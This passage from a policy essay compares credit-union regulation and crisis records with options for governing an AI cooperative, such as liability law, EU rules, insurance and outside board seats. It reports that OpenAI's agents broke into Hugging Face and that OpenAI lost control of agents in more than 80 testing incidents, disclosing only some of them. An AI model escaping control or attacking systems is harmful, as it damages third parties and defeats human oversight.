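In September 2010 the regulator banned corporates from buying private-label mortgage securities and tied their capital requirements to the risks they took. NCUA's *Corporate Credit Unions* (2010) also describes new governance rules and a duty to take corrective action when capital runs low. Corporates could no longer return contributed capital early without official permission, according to NCUA's *Corporate Credit Union Regulatory Reform* (2010). A similar rule would stop members of an AI cooperative from withdrawing their money just before people it had harmed won in court.

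The new rules also let corporates raise every kind of capital from non-members. NCUA's *Corporate Credit Unions* (2015) explains that when members supply nearly all the capital, a corporate's losses damage their finances too. If 1,000 universities had each put $10 million into an AI consortium, a disaster would hurt all of them at once, just when the consortium needed to ask them for more money. Outside investors could absorb some of the loss, but they might want influence in return.

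Congress's auditors, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), were also concerned that the regulator had often acted too late, or not at all, against credit unions that later failed. Its rules required it to step in when capital fell, but a credit union can be in trouble before its capital falls. GAO recommended considering other warning signs as triggers. A regulator of AI developers could likewise investigate whenever a model escaped control in a test, without waiting for it to harm someone.

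### How other banks did in the same crisis

Cooperative banking was safer than these two failures make it look. Between January 2008 and June 2011, 85 ordinary credit unions failed, about 1 per cent of the total, holding less than 1 per cent of credit unions' assets. Over the same period, more than 4 per cent of America's insured banks failed, about 370 out of roughly 8,500. One of them, Washington Mutual, had assets of about $300 billion.

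Europe's record was more mixed. The British government put about £45 billion into the investor-owned Royal Bank of Scotland, whereas the Co-operative Bank received no public money. In the Netherlands, the cooperative Rabobank took no state aid, while ING, a listed company, received €10 billion from the government. But in France, two cooperative groups controlled Natixis, an investment bank that lost heavily, and the state put several billion euros into the groups as they merged.

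The American comparison probably makes credit unions look better than they should. Most are small, and the law limits how much they can lend to businesses. Some might also have failed if the regulator hadn't rescued the corporate credit unions they relied on. Even so, there is little sign that member ownership made banks more likely to fail. It may have made them safer, since managers without share options had less to gain from risky bets.

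An AI cooperative probably wouldn't be as cautious as a credit union. A local credit union can do well for decades without growing much, but a frontier developer that stopped advancing would soon lose its customers. Credit unions also had a regulator with the power to close them, yet their failures still cost the insurance fund more than $1.5 billion from 2010 to 2020, according to GAO's *National Credit Union Administration* (2021).

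### Would AI law reach a cooperative?

AI developers have no equivalent of a banking regulator, but governments can already use more general laws against them. On 16 November 2026, California sued OpenAI over its agents' July break-in at Hugging Face. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the state accuses OpenAI of ignoring warning signs and misleading the public about safety. The state says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

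California relies on its Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and on public nuisance law, which covers interference with a community's shared rights. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, reports that the state considers the attack "entirely foreseeable". According to Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, OpenAI responded that the suit appears to single it out for a problem that every major lab has identified, and pointed to its published reports and new safeguards.

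California wants the court to order changes and to make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged violations. It also seeks $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the two defendants would owe a total of $400,000. If it counted a misleading statement to each of a million customers as a separate violation, they would owe $5 billion. A large company could survive some penalties in this range that would bankrupt a cooperative.

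The suit names the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation as well as the company it controls, so California evidently doesn't think a charitable purpose protects an organization from liability. A cooperative that did business in the state would have no obvious exemption either. Its members would probably be safe from personal claims, but its managers might not be. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on grounds including negligence and public nuisance, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). In the complaint, the Florida Attorney General asks the court to hold Altman personally liable. Volunteer directors of a cooperative might well resign if they faced that risk without insurance.

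#### Europe's powers and the American bills

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models and restrict their sale. The Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The limit is therefore €15 million for any developer with a turnover below €500 million. That would be five times the yearly income of a cooperative that earned €3 million, although the Commission must keep its fines proportionate.

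These rules apply to any organisation that develops a general-purpose model and puts it on the European market, even free of charge. A cooperative whose model was used only by its own members might argue that the model was never on the market, but the Act's preamble says that the rules should always cover the most capable models. The Act largely exempts research and testing before release, so the rules might not cover accidents like the one in July.

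Congress has not yet passed a comparable law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three main proposals that would each let the government block dangerous models. One, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act, would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties. Depending on the final wording, an injured person might no longer have to prove that the developer was careless.

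| Law | Cooperative that trains a model | Federation across borders | Body that only runs others' models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's existing laws | Yes, if it does business in the state | Yes for members in the state, but harder for a foreign central body | Yes, for its own service and its claims about safety |
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU | Yes, for whichever body offers the model there | Mostly no, unless it changes the model substantially |
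| Draft SAFE AI Act | Probably | Unclear which body would count as the developer | Probably not |

A body like the Inference Cooperative would escape most of the duties placed on developers. That exemption is reasonable when the cooperative can't change how a model behaves, but it could leave an injured person with nobody to sue except a developer in another country. The cooperative should at least answer for what it controls, such as which models it offers and which safeguards it removes.

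In a federation, people harmed by a model would have difficulty finding a member with the money to compensate them. Suppose that 20 national cooperatives set up a central body to train a model, and each then sold access in its own country. If the central body caused harm, it might have few assets, and limited liability might protect the 20 cooperatives. Governments could require the members to guarantee the central body's debts before letting them sell the service. Credit unions already accept a similar arrangement by paying charges that cover the costs of one another's failures.

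### A say for people who never joined

Lawsuits and fines mostly come after the harm. To give non-members a say beforehand, a cooperative could reserve seats on its board for people nominated by consumer groups or a public safety institute. Under English law those directors would still owe their duties to the cooperative, so they couldn't simply vote for whatever suited the public. The cooperative could reduce this problem by making the safety of non-members one of its official purposes, which every director would then have to respect.

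A golden share would give an outside body more power by letting it veto a release of the weights or of any model above an agreed level of danger. The veto should cover only decisions like these, because a body that could also block budgets or prices would end up running the cooperative. If a single government appointed the body, it could use the veto to deny the service to a rival country, so several independent organisations should share the appointments.

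#### Compulsory insurance

Insurance would give non-members a better chance of compensation, though not a vote. If an AI cooperative had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of damage, full cover would cost at least $10 million a year, or $10 for each of a million members. If the chance were 1 in 100, each member would pay at least $100. Nobody has enough experience of such accidents to know which estimate is closer, so insurers might charge a great deal or refuse to cover the largest losses.

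American nuclear operators share the cost of a major accident. Each buys private insurance, and if the damage exceeds that cover, all of them must contribute to a fund that could reach about $16 billion. AI developers, whether corporate or cooperative, could do the same. They would have a strong financial reason to report a careless competitor. But the largest labs might use the fund's safety standards to keep small cooperatives out.

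#### Public supervision

A supervisor could inspect the cooperative regularly and order it to correct faults before anyone was harmed. It could also require the cooperative to report every loss of control in testing, so that the public didn't have to rely on whatever the managers chose to disclose. But supervision doesn't guarantee safety. The Co-operative Bank's regulator repeatedly warned the bank's managers but still approved an unsuitable chair, and the American credit union regulator was often slow to act against failing credit unions.

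Supporters of cooperatives could object that all these measures return control to outsiders. An insurer's conditions or a supervisor's orders could override a members' vote, and independence from outside control is one of the movement's principles. This is a serious objection to letting a regulator decide who may stand for election, since the regulator could exclude its critics, but it is much less persuasive against rules that protect people who had no vote. American credit unions have also kept their elected boards even though their regulator can seize the credit unions.
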